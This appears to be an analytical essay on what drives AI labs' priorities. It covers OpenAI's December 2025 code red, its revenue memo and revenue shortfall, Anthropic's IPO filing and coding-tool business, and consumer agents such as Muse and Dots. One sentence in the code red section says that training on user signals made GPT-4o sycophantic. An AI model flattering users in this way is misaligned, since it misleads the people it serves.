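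OpenAI had kept working on reasoning. If mass demand had been setting the research agenda, the company would have moved people from reasoning to work that ordinary users noticed. It could have stayed with reasoning because its researchers saw it as the way to AGI, or because programmers and companies were willing to pay for it. The employees' account doesn't show which.

### The code red of December 2025

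On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at programming, according to a *Financial Times* report reprinted in *The Irish Times* as "OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits".

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to each person and to answer a wider range of questions. He also called for more use of user signals, the method that had made GPT-4o popular and sycophantic. To free up staff, OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising, agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, an assistant that prepares a personal daily briefing. Altman told employees to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

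The *Journal* described a split inside OpenAI between product and finance executives, who wanted more resources for ChatGPT, and researchers, who put progress toward AGI first. According to the newspaper, Altman sided with the executives in his memo. OpenAI denied that the two aims conflict, saying it plans to spread the benefits of AGI by getting as many people as possible to use its tools. The aims may be compatible in the long term, but engineers who spend eight weeks making ChatGPT faster have less time for other work.

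Of the three explanations, mass demand fits the code red best. Altman delayed advertising, a new source of revenue, to improve the product for existing users, most of whom paid nothing. The delay cost OpenAI little, however, because it was testing advertisements by February 2026. Even at the $3 billion a year that advertising was bringing in by late 2026, a ten-week delay would have cost less than $600 million, and a new advertising business earns far less than that at first.

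The alarm also began when a rival released a stronger model. If OpenAI's leaders had cared only about everyday users, losing on a benchmark would have worried them less than the popularity of Google's image generator, which had been drawing people to Gemini since August. OpenAI kept working on frontier models, releasing GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and promoting it mainly for professional work. The company seems to have put mass demand ahead of side projects and advertising, but putting it ahead of the next training run would have been stronger evidence that demand drives its choices.

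### Researchers who left over resources

In February 2026, ten current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to several people close to the company, those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee said they felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

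Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this led to a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

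People familiar with the dispute said Tworek left because Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought language models were more promising. Pachocki may therefore have been betting on which research would work, rather than choosing product over research. Even a lab that cared only about reaching AGI would have to turn down some of its researchers' ideas.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account, saying that long-term research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and that hundreds of projects were exploring questions beyond any single product. Chen's statement and the employees' complaints can both be true. For example, if research gets 60 of every 100 chips and language models go from using 50 of those 60 to using 56, other research falls from ten chips to four, a cut of 60%, while research as a whole still has a majority.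 The meaning of Chen's statement also depends on what OpenAI counts as long-term research, since work on a better language model can serve both ChatGPT and the search for AGI.

The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. The mass-demand explanation doesn't easily account for this, since images were among the fastest-growing uses of ChatGPT. Part of the reason may be that the image generator that attracted so many people in spring 2025 was built into GPT-4o. OpenAI could give users the pictures they wanted by improving its main model, so it had less need for a separate image team.

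Two other departures had less to do with computation. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study of message records, left after suggesting that OpenAI was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted the company. His complaint is a reason to be more careful with the usage studies OpenAI has published since.

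Ten sources are a lot for a report of this kind, and their accounts of refused credits are specific, even though people who leave a company often have grievances and researchers without enough chips would complain at any lab. The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that OpenAI concentrated on language models at the expense of other research. Both sides of the dispute between product and research stood to gain from this, because the product side got a better ChatGPT and researchers who believed in language models got more chips for the approach they thought would lead to AGI.

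Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the quality of OpenAI's models mattered less than the size of its audience. Xiao told the *Financial Times* that asking whether the company had the best model was "the wrong question". In Xiao's view, OpenAI's main protection against rivals had shifted from research to the habits of its hundreds of millions of users. Within ten months, OpenAI had stopped treating its number of users as its main measure of success.

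### The turn to programmers and businesses

OpenAI's priorities began to change again within weeks. In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, had told staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on coding and business customers. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora. The company had paused work on video in December to focus on ChatGPT's everyday users, a different group from the customers it was now pursuing.

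OpenAI had also changed which rival it focused on. Competition from Google, which seeks the same mass audience, had set off the code red. In April, Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, sent staff a four-page strategy memo that The Verge obtained. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Dresser spent a significant part of it arguing that Anthropic was not as big as it looked. Anthropic sells mainly to programmers and companies, and Dresser probably gave it that much space because she saw those customers as the ones to win.

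Dresser's reassurance did not hold up for long. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). The *Journal* later judged that OpenAI had spent most of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and productivity tools, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the newspaper's reporting. The effort had some success. The programming agent Codex spread to lawyers and salespeople, and enterprise sales doubled in the third quarter.

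This change fits the paying-minority explanation best. OpenAI closed Sora, a video app aimed at the general public, and put its effort into products for the customers who spend the most. Video also takes a great deal of computation, so the closure freed chips that could be used to serve paying users or train models. The closure alone would be weak evidence, since any company might drop an app that costs more than it earns, but it is stronger evidence when combined with the new emphasis on coding and business.

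OpenAI continued to serve its free users. In August it removed message limits on free text chats. It also brought back the advertising that the code red had delayed. By late 2026, ChatGPT advertising had reached a run rate of $3 billion, as 박 reports, or about 6% of OpenAI's total. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to keep a large free audience, though not a very strong one. OpenAI said in December that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million paid for a subscription. Divided among the other 1.1 billion, $3 billion comes to about $2.70 per person per year. A subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan brings in as much as 88 free users.

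OpenAI's leadership also changed in August. Simo, Dresser and longtime operating chief Brad Lightcap were out, and Brockman was running the company day to day while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reports that Brockman took charge of all consumer and enterprise product teams, including ChatGPT and Codex, and of building new computing infrastructure.

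Executives leave for many reasons, some of them personal, so the departures are weak evidence about strategy. The new division of work is more informative. Simo had described researchers bringing her results and asking how she would use them in products. Brockman oversees both the products and the building of the data centers they run on, so one executive can weigh free chat against business agents. That makes conflicts between mass demand and paying customers easier to settle, but it doesn't show which will take priority. Brockman, a co-founder, wants one system for home and work, and this arrangement would suit that plan whoever the main customer turned out to be.

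OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had decided against a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). The decision also gave the company another year to improve its finances.

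### The missed revenue target

OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what it had expected, according to a *Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion.

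OpenAI may have been less than 20% behind its revenue target. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, describes the target as one for the fourth quarter. If it applied to the end of December, OpenAI still had a month left. Steady growth from $50 billion to $62 billion over three months would have brought the run rate to about $58 billion by the end of November, so OpenAI would have been about 14% behind schedule. But the target already allowed for slower growth. It required revenue to grow by about a quarter in three months, after growing by nearly half in the third quarter.

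The *Journal*'s sources largely blamed the stall on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well GPT-6.2 operated a computer. New competitors can't explain much of the stall, because Google's well-received Neon model came out only in late November and Amazon's first open model followed in December.

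If the sources are right, a disappointing frontier model can cost OpenAI billions of dollars a year in expected revenue, even though most ChatGPT users hardly noticed earlier improvements. This is possible because the people who notice are often the ones who pay. A programmer who finds that a rival's model writes better code can switch within a day, while someone who asks about recipes has little reason to. However, 박 reports that individuals as well as businesses spent less than OpenAI had hoped. Few individuals would have canceled a subscription over a coding test, so a disappointing model probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

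OpenAI replied that it was still "in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential" of AI. It pointed to the growth of its enterprise sales in the third quarter, its advertising business and new opportunities in cybersecurity. None of this contradicts the *Journal*, since the third quarter ended just before the reported stall. OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates its run rate. A company can annualize the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day, and a run rate based on a good September could make normal sales in November look like stagnation.

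A slowdown was serious because OpenAI was spending so much. Its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). But because revenue grew, the loss in dollars still rose, from about $10 billion to $10.9 billion. The company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and had about $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that rate. It had also committed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue run rate in November.

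OpenAI was counting on rapid growth to meet these bills. 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion, revenue in 2027 would be less than half the forecast. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, after first discussing $30 billion.

### Brockman's memo on "time-discounted revenue"

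On December 3, 2026, the day the *Journal* published its report, Brockman sent staff a memo that replaced user numbers with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's most important measure. Bloomberg, which saw the memo, reported it the next day. Brockman told employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Constantin reports that he called weekly users one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". About a year earlier, OpenAI's goals had included raising daily users by 5%.

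Discounting means counting money that arrives later as worth less today. With a discount rate of *r* a year, revenue that arrives in *t* years has this value now:

value today = revenue / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Two invented projects show the effect at a rate of 20% a year.

| Project | Revenue | When it arrives | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent for accountants | $100 million | In six months | 100 / 1.2^0.5 = $91 million |
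| A free feature that leads some users to subscribe | $130 million | In two years | 130 / 1.2^2 = $90 million |

The free feature would eventually bring in 30% more than the agent, but the agent scores slightly higher on this measure. At a discount rate of 10%, the feature would score higher, with $107 million to the agent's $95 million. The choice of rate therefore determines how much the measure favors earlier money, and press accounts of the memo don't give a rate.

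The "second step" further weakens the case for the free feature, because the accountants pay when they get the agent, while users who like a free feature may never subscribe. If the chance that they subscribe is 60%, the feature's expected value at the 20% rate falls to $54 million.

New users still have value under this measure. If ten million new users behaved like OpenAI's existing ones, about 830,000 would subscribe, and they would pay $200 million a year if they all chose Plus. The rest would bring in about $25 million from advertisements. In practice, many would choose the cheaper Go plan, and people who have resisted using ChatGPT until now are probably less willing to pay than those who joined early. A count of weekly users doesn't show these differences, so Brockman had a good reason to prefer a measure in money.

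Revenue is also an imperfect measure because it leaves out the cost of serving customers, and those who pay the most aren't always the most profitable. Brockman partly addressed this by linking revenue to efficiency. He wrote that the less computation OpenAI wastes, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

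Brockman also wanted results sooner, writing that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs, and above all for reasoning models. Keeping these models at the frontier would be the company's most sustained investment, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), and Brockman expected them to be the most important basis of revenue over the next two years.

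The memo matches the paying-minority explanation more closely than any other change of priority that year. That explanation predicts that managers will watch revenue, that chips will go to paying customers and that those customers will get new capabilities first. Brockman endorsed all three. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before it could offer the capability to everyone. Neely, who advises companies, told buyers to treat the memo as a change in whom OpenAI is building for.

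The change may be smaller than that. Free and cheap plans will remain, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still intends to increase its weekly users. Paying customers had also been getting new capabilities first for some time. OpenAI released Astra to businesses and subscribers on its most expensive plans in September, three months before the memo. Brockman may have been describing how OpenAI already worked. He could expect a memo to thousands of employees to leak, and a company about to go public would want investors to see an emphasis on revenue.

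The memo is harder to reconcile with the research-led explanation, in which investors fund a lab's scientific aims and products come later. For years, OpenAI's investors accepted large losses because of what they hoped its research might achieve. Brockman now expected public markets to examine its business figures, and he told staff to welcome the pressures of "running a disciplined business" while resisting any that interfered with the mission. Research on reasoning kept its privileged position, but Brockman justified it by the revenue it would bring. Researchers who care only about AGI can accept that justification as long as stronger models keep selling. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 showed that OpenAI can't count on every release to sell well.

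## Anthropic, coding tools and business buyers

OpenAI spent most of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, which had a much smaller public audience. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, each week in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic nevertheless overtook OpenAI in revenue that spring without a mass consumer product, mainly by selling to programmers and companies.

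Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because the company went public. It filed a prospectus in October 2026 and on November 18 priced its shares at $83, which would raise about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the figures in it deserve more trust than the leaks behind most of what is known about OpenAI's finances.

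### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company took in more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*.

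| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI counting partner sales in full (rough estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |

The last column is there because the two companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's run rate therefore appeared as $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October. The higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method.

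The estimate multiplies OpenAI's revenue by the same ratio, 1.4, which may not hold for every quarter. 董, citing Bloomberg, reports in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* that investors who tried to convert one company's figures into the other's concluded that they had too little information to do it accurately.

However, Anthropic's lead in the second quarter doesn't depend on the exact ratio. About 48% of its sales in the first half went through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the share was the same in the second quarter, those sales came to about $5.5 billion. The cloud companies would have had to keep about 88% of that money to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's.

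### Who pays Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.1 billion, or 80% of its revenue, from customers who paid by use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese article on the company's prospectus. The subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans for companies and the Pro and Max plans for individuals, so individual subscribers supplied less than a fifth of revenue, and perhaps much less. The business share can't be calculated exactly, because some customers who pay by use are developers working on their own.

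The number of Anthropic customers that spent over $100,000 in twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, averaging about $1.7 billion each. A lab with customers that large has a strong reason to ask what they want next.

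Anthropic's best-known product for these customers is Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes, tests and corrects software. The company released an early version in February 2025. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code's revenue run rate had passed $2.5 billion a year later. Anthropic put its total run rate at $14 billion when it raised money in early 2026, so Claude Code supplied roughly 18% of revenue. That share understates programming's importance, since other companies can build coding tools on Claude and pay through the API.

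Programmers who use Claude Code can bring Anthropic far more revenue than office workers. In the third quarter, people on the Enterprise plan who didn't use it spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. This compares average users with the highest spenders, so it exaggerates the difference between a typical office worker and a typical programmer. Still, if 5 of every 100 employees spent 20 times as much as each of the other 95, those five would supply just over half of the revenue.

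### Why a better model sells more tokens

A chat subscriber pays the same monthly price whether or not the model can do a hard task. A company that pays by the token can decide task by task, and it gains by trying the model when:

(chance of success) × (value of the finished task) > (price of the tokens) + (cost of checking the result)

Suppose fixing a software bug is worth $200 to a company, an attempt uses $10 of tokens, and a programmer spends $60 worth of time checking the result. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, an attempt is worth $60 on average and costs $70, so the company doesn't buy the tokens. If a new model succeeds 60% of the time, an attempt is worth $120, and the lab sells $10 of tokens for every such bug. The lab could raise the price to almost $60 before the company stopped buying.

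Small improvements in a model's accuracy matter more on long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 78%. For someone who only asks single questions, the same improvement would reduce mistakes from one answer in 50 to one in 200, which they might never notice. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, for example by running the program they have written, so the difference is usually smaller. But this may largely explain why businesses pay for improvements that chat users overlook.

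Anthropic's accounts fit this mechanism. The company earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. By its own measure, which excludes individual subscribers, business customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Better models may have contributed to this increase, but customers may also have given Claude to more of their staff, and new products such as Claude Code gave them more ways to spend.

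A better model can also reduce revenue from each task. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, customers have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced the company's revenue growth that quarter by about $600 million. Research therefore raises revenue only if the new work it makes possible brings in more than customers save on existing work.

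The incentive is different for flat-rate subscriptions, because Anthropic's costs go up when a subscriber gives Claude more work but its revenue doesn't. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had changed usage limits before and might do so again, which could damage its reputation.

### What people use Claude for

The Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's published research on the use of its models, covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. It also tracks whether people collaborate with Claude on tasks or delegate them.

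Programming makes up a much larger share of work use in Claude than in ChatGPT. A third of work-related conversations with Claude were about programming, according to a figure OpenAI's researchers cited in 2025. In ChatGPT, the share would be about 16% of work messages even if every message about programming were for work.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 users, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. According to an automatically generated summary, DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), changing existing code made up 26% of use and writing new code 25%. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did about 80% of the execution. This differs from a chat in which someone asks for advice and then acts on it alone.

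The same study found that an expert's prompt led to twice as many actions and five times as much text as a novice's. Where Anthropic charges by the token, its revenue therefore depends on customers' skill as well as the model. That gives some support to OpenAI's view that many people could get more from existing models, though experts may simply have bigger jobs to hand over.

A later study allows a direct comparison between chat and the coding agent, but only for scientific research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions, and that data analysis made up 33.7% of those in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Scientists in an accompanying survey thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results, but they seem to hand over the work that is easiest to do on a computer.

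These studies count sessions, which vary in length even more than messages do. Revenue is a better measure of how far automated use outweighs chat in Anthropic's business, though an imperfect one, because people can also run Claude Code on a subscription.

### Whether businesses want the strongest model

Anthropic charges premium prices and grew faster than OpenAI for most of 2026, which suggests that many businesses will pay for capability. A November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers also supports this, finding that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on AI models and 54% of their spending on models for coding, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so a similar result from a neutral source would be more convincing.

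Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a "rough patch", noting that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, the quarter is rough evidence that businesses compare models and move their spending when a rival gets ahead.

Most of the third quarter's growth may have come early. Anthropic announced a run rate of $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion a month. Revenue for the whole quarter averaged just under $5.7 billion a month, which leaves little room for growth in August and September. Astra came out in September, so it can't have caused a slowdown that began in August. Run rates are too rough to support a more detailed conclusion.

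A shortage of chips could have had the same effect. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. It bought extra capacity on short contracts at much higher prices than under its long-term deals, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. No company can keep growing by 144% every three months, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that AI use falls in the summer.

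Many businesses are content with models that are not the best available. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. A US House committee report of November 2026 describes American firms adopting cheap Chinese open-weight models. The growth of the cheapest models on OpenRouter is consistent with these reports.

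Revenue figures understate this demand, because a company that downloads an open-weight model pays for chips or a hosting service but may pay the developer nothing. Counting the companies that use Chinese models can overstate demand, because some are only trying them out.

A single company can also use both kinds of model, for the same reason that ChatGPT's router sent only some questions to a reasoning model. A cheap model may be good enough to sort customers' emails, while a strong one is easily worth its higher price for fixing the $200 bug.

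AI's small share of working hours and the median firm's tiny AI spending among firms on Ramp suggest that many firms have hardly reached the point of choosing. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Fried reports that the technology analyst Ben Bajarin took this as a sign that "we are so early". It could also mean that most large companies have found only a few jobs for which AI is worth the price.

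Some of the demand for Anthropic's strongest models comes from customers it doesn't want. People who broke its rules accounted for between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation. If they are right, rival developers are paying for frontier capability to copy it into models that will compete with Claude on price.

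### Coding and other kinds of work

Most of this is evidence of demand for capability in one field, programming, which suits AI agents unusually well. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, often without a person's help. Programmers are expensive, so even a partly reliable agent can save a lot of money. A team can also usually undo a bad change before it reaches customers. A legal brief or a sales plan has no such automatic test, and its mistakes may take months to show.

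Menlo Ventures' two figures suggest that Anthropic's advantage was smaller outside coding. If coding made up half of companies' spending on AI models, and Anthropic had 54% of coding and 40% overall, its share of the rest would be 26%. The published figures don't give the actual split, but Anthropic's share would be lower outside coding whatever the split was.

Anthropic is now trying to extend its success with coding tools to general office work. In January 2026 it released an early version of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step business tasks. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". The faster adoption is less impressive given that Anthropic had far more customers in 2026 than when it launched Claude Code a year earlier.

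The spending figures are a better guide, and they are mixed. An office worker on the Enterprise plan who spends, say, $70 a month pays more than three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, so companies clearly see some value outside programming. But one of the heaviest Claude Code users spends about as much as 20 of these workers. If the gap narrows as Cowork improves, that would be good evidence of demand for more general ability, whereas a lasting gap would mainly show that companies pay a great deal for help with programming. Whether training a model to program also makes it better at other things is a separate question.

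### Ordinary users of Claude

Anthropic's revenue from consumers is growing, though it is hard to tell how fast. Subscription revenue, some of which came from company plans, was about eight times as high in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025. It grew slightly faster than revenue from metered use. The prospectus does not say how many daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers Anthropic has, figures that OpenAI has often announced for itself. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

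Consumers bring Anthropic little money directly, and it treats free users largely as a way to find business customers. It records the cost of answering them under sales and marketing, alongside advertising and partner fees. Programmers often start using Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it, so Anthropic needs a smaller sales force. It warned investors that a rival with a stronger consumer business could win these programmers first.

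Consumers seem to have had little influence on Anthropic's products. Anthropic wrote that it organizes its research priorities and product plans around business use. In September 2026 it began merging Cowork, an agent built for office work, with Claude's chat application. This brought the agent to ordinary users, who can move from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4o, which it trained on the choices of chat users and then sold to developers. Claude also carries no advertising, so Anthropic has one less reason to keep people chatting.

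### Research aims and paying customers at Anthropic

Anthropic's choices fit the paying-minority explanation well, and the research-led explanation almost as well. Mowshowitz says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A model that is good at programming serves that plan and is also what the company's largest customers want to buy. A decision to improve Claude's programming is therefore weak evidence of which motive came first.

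Investors also have limited power to stop research spending they dislike. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders and the trust could keep funding research that shareholders considered a waste, but so far they have had little need to. They would face a harder choice if promising research unrelated to programming needed the chips that serve Claude Code.

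## Personal agents sold to the general public

Most requests to ChatGPT, such as those for everyday advice or help with wording, require little that weaker models can't do. In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering the public personal agents, which depend much more on the model's ability. These agents browse websites, send email and buy things, often over many steps and while their owners are doing something else. If ordinary people want them, mass demand may be turning into demand for frontier capability, and labs would less often have to choose between consumer demand and capability.

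### Why errands need reliable models

A user can ignore a chat assistant's poor answer or ask again, but an agent's errors compound over the course of a task. Suppose booking a weekend trip takes 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99.5% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. If the first agent caught and repaired half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step would rise to 97.5% and it would complete about 60% of trips.

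Delegating the errand makes sense when:

(chance of success) × (value of the time saved) > (chance of failure) × (cost of a mistake)

Suppose an agent saves $10 worth of time when it succeeds and costs $40 when it makes a mistake, perhaps by buying a ticket for the wrong day. To be worth using, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time, which takes about 98.9% accuracy per step on a 20-step task. People have a good reason to use an agent only once it passes this level, so demand could appear quite suddenly as models improve, even if there was no sign of it in earlier message records.

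A company can also make a weaker agent useful by having it ask permission before it spends money. If checking takes $2 worth of the user's time and catches every mistake, even the agent that succeeds 36% of the time is worth using, because it saves $3.60 on average before subtracting the $2. OpenAI has built such a step into its Dots agents. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that US subscribers can approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Approval helps less with mistakes the user can't see, such as overlooking a cheaper flight.

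### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, or about one in 40 people there, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Osmonbekov reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that Muse is free unless people want more tokens or more advanced models. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

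OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks after Muse, at first only for individuals on the $100-a-month Pro plan and some business customers. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and all of its tasks originally ran on GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. It told reporters that Pro users had helped make the product more reliable and that its models now used fewer tokens (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

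The two launches fit different explanations of what drives product choices. Meta offered Muse to everyone and hopes to earn money from the shops, which fits the mass demand explanation. OpenAI started with a paying minority and moved to a cheaper plan once its costs fell. But Meta also charges for its more advanced models, so the popularity of free Muse doesn't show how many people want its strongest model.

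Cost is a problem for companies selling these agents. Elon Musk called the cost of Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal agent, "unsustainably high relative to revenue", although *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Muse would need a lot of computation in the near term. Meta aims to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

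### How many people keep using Muse

Setting up an account takes a few minutes and shows little more than curiosity. Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be 2.5 million people. That is a respectable number for a new product, but Meta's other apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

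Retention, the share of people who return to an app a given number of days after installing it, is better evidence of lasting demand. The market research firm Sensor Tower put Muse's seven-day retention in the US at 30% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Citing research by Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley, 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) reports that by December 4, seven-day retention had reached 45% and 14-day retention 37%, about four-fifths of the seven-day rate.

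Facebook's figures were almost the same, at 43% and 38%. The comparison slightly favors Facebook, because many people who install it today already have an account and know they will use it. However, the improvement since October may not mean that Muse got better. Meta launched it in several more countries over that period, where users may differ from the first American ones. Notifications about an agent's work can also bring people back, and some of those visits may be to correct the agent.

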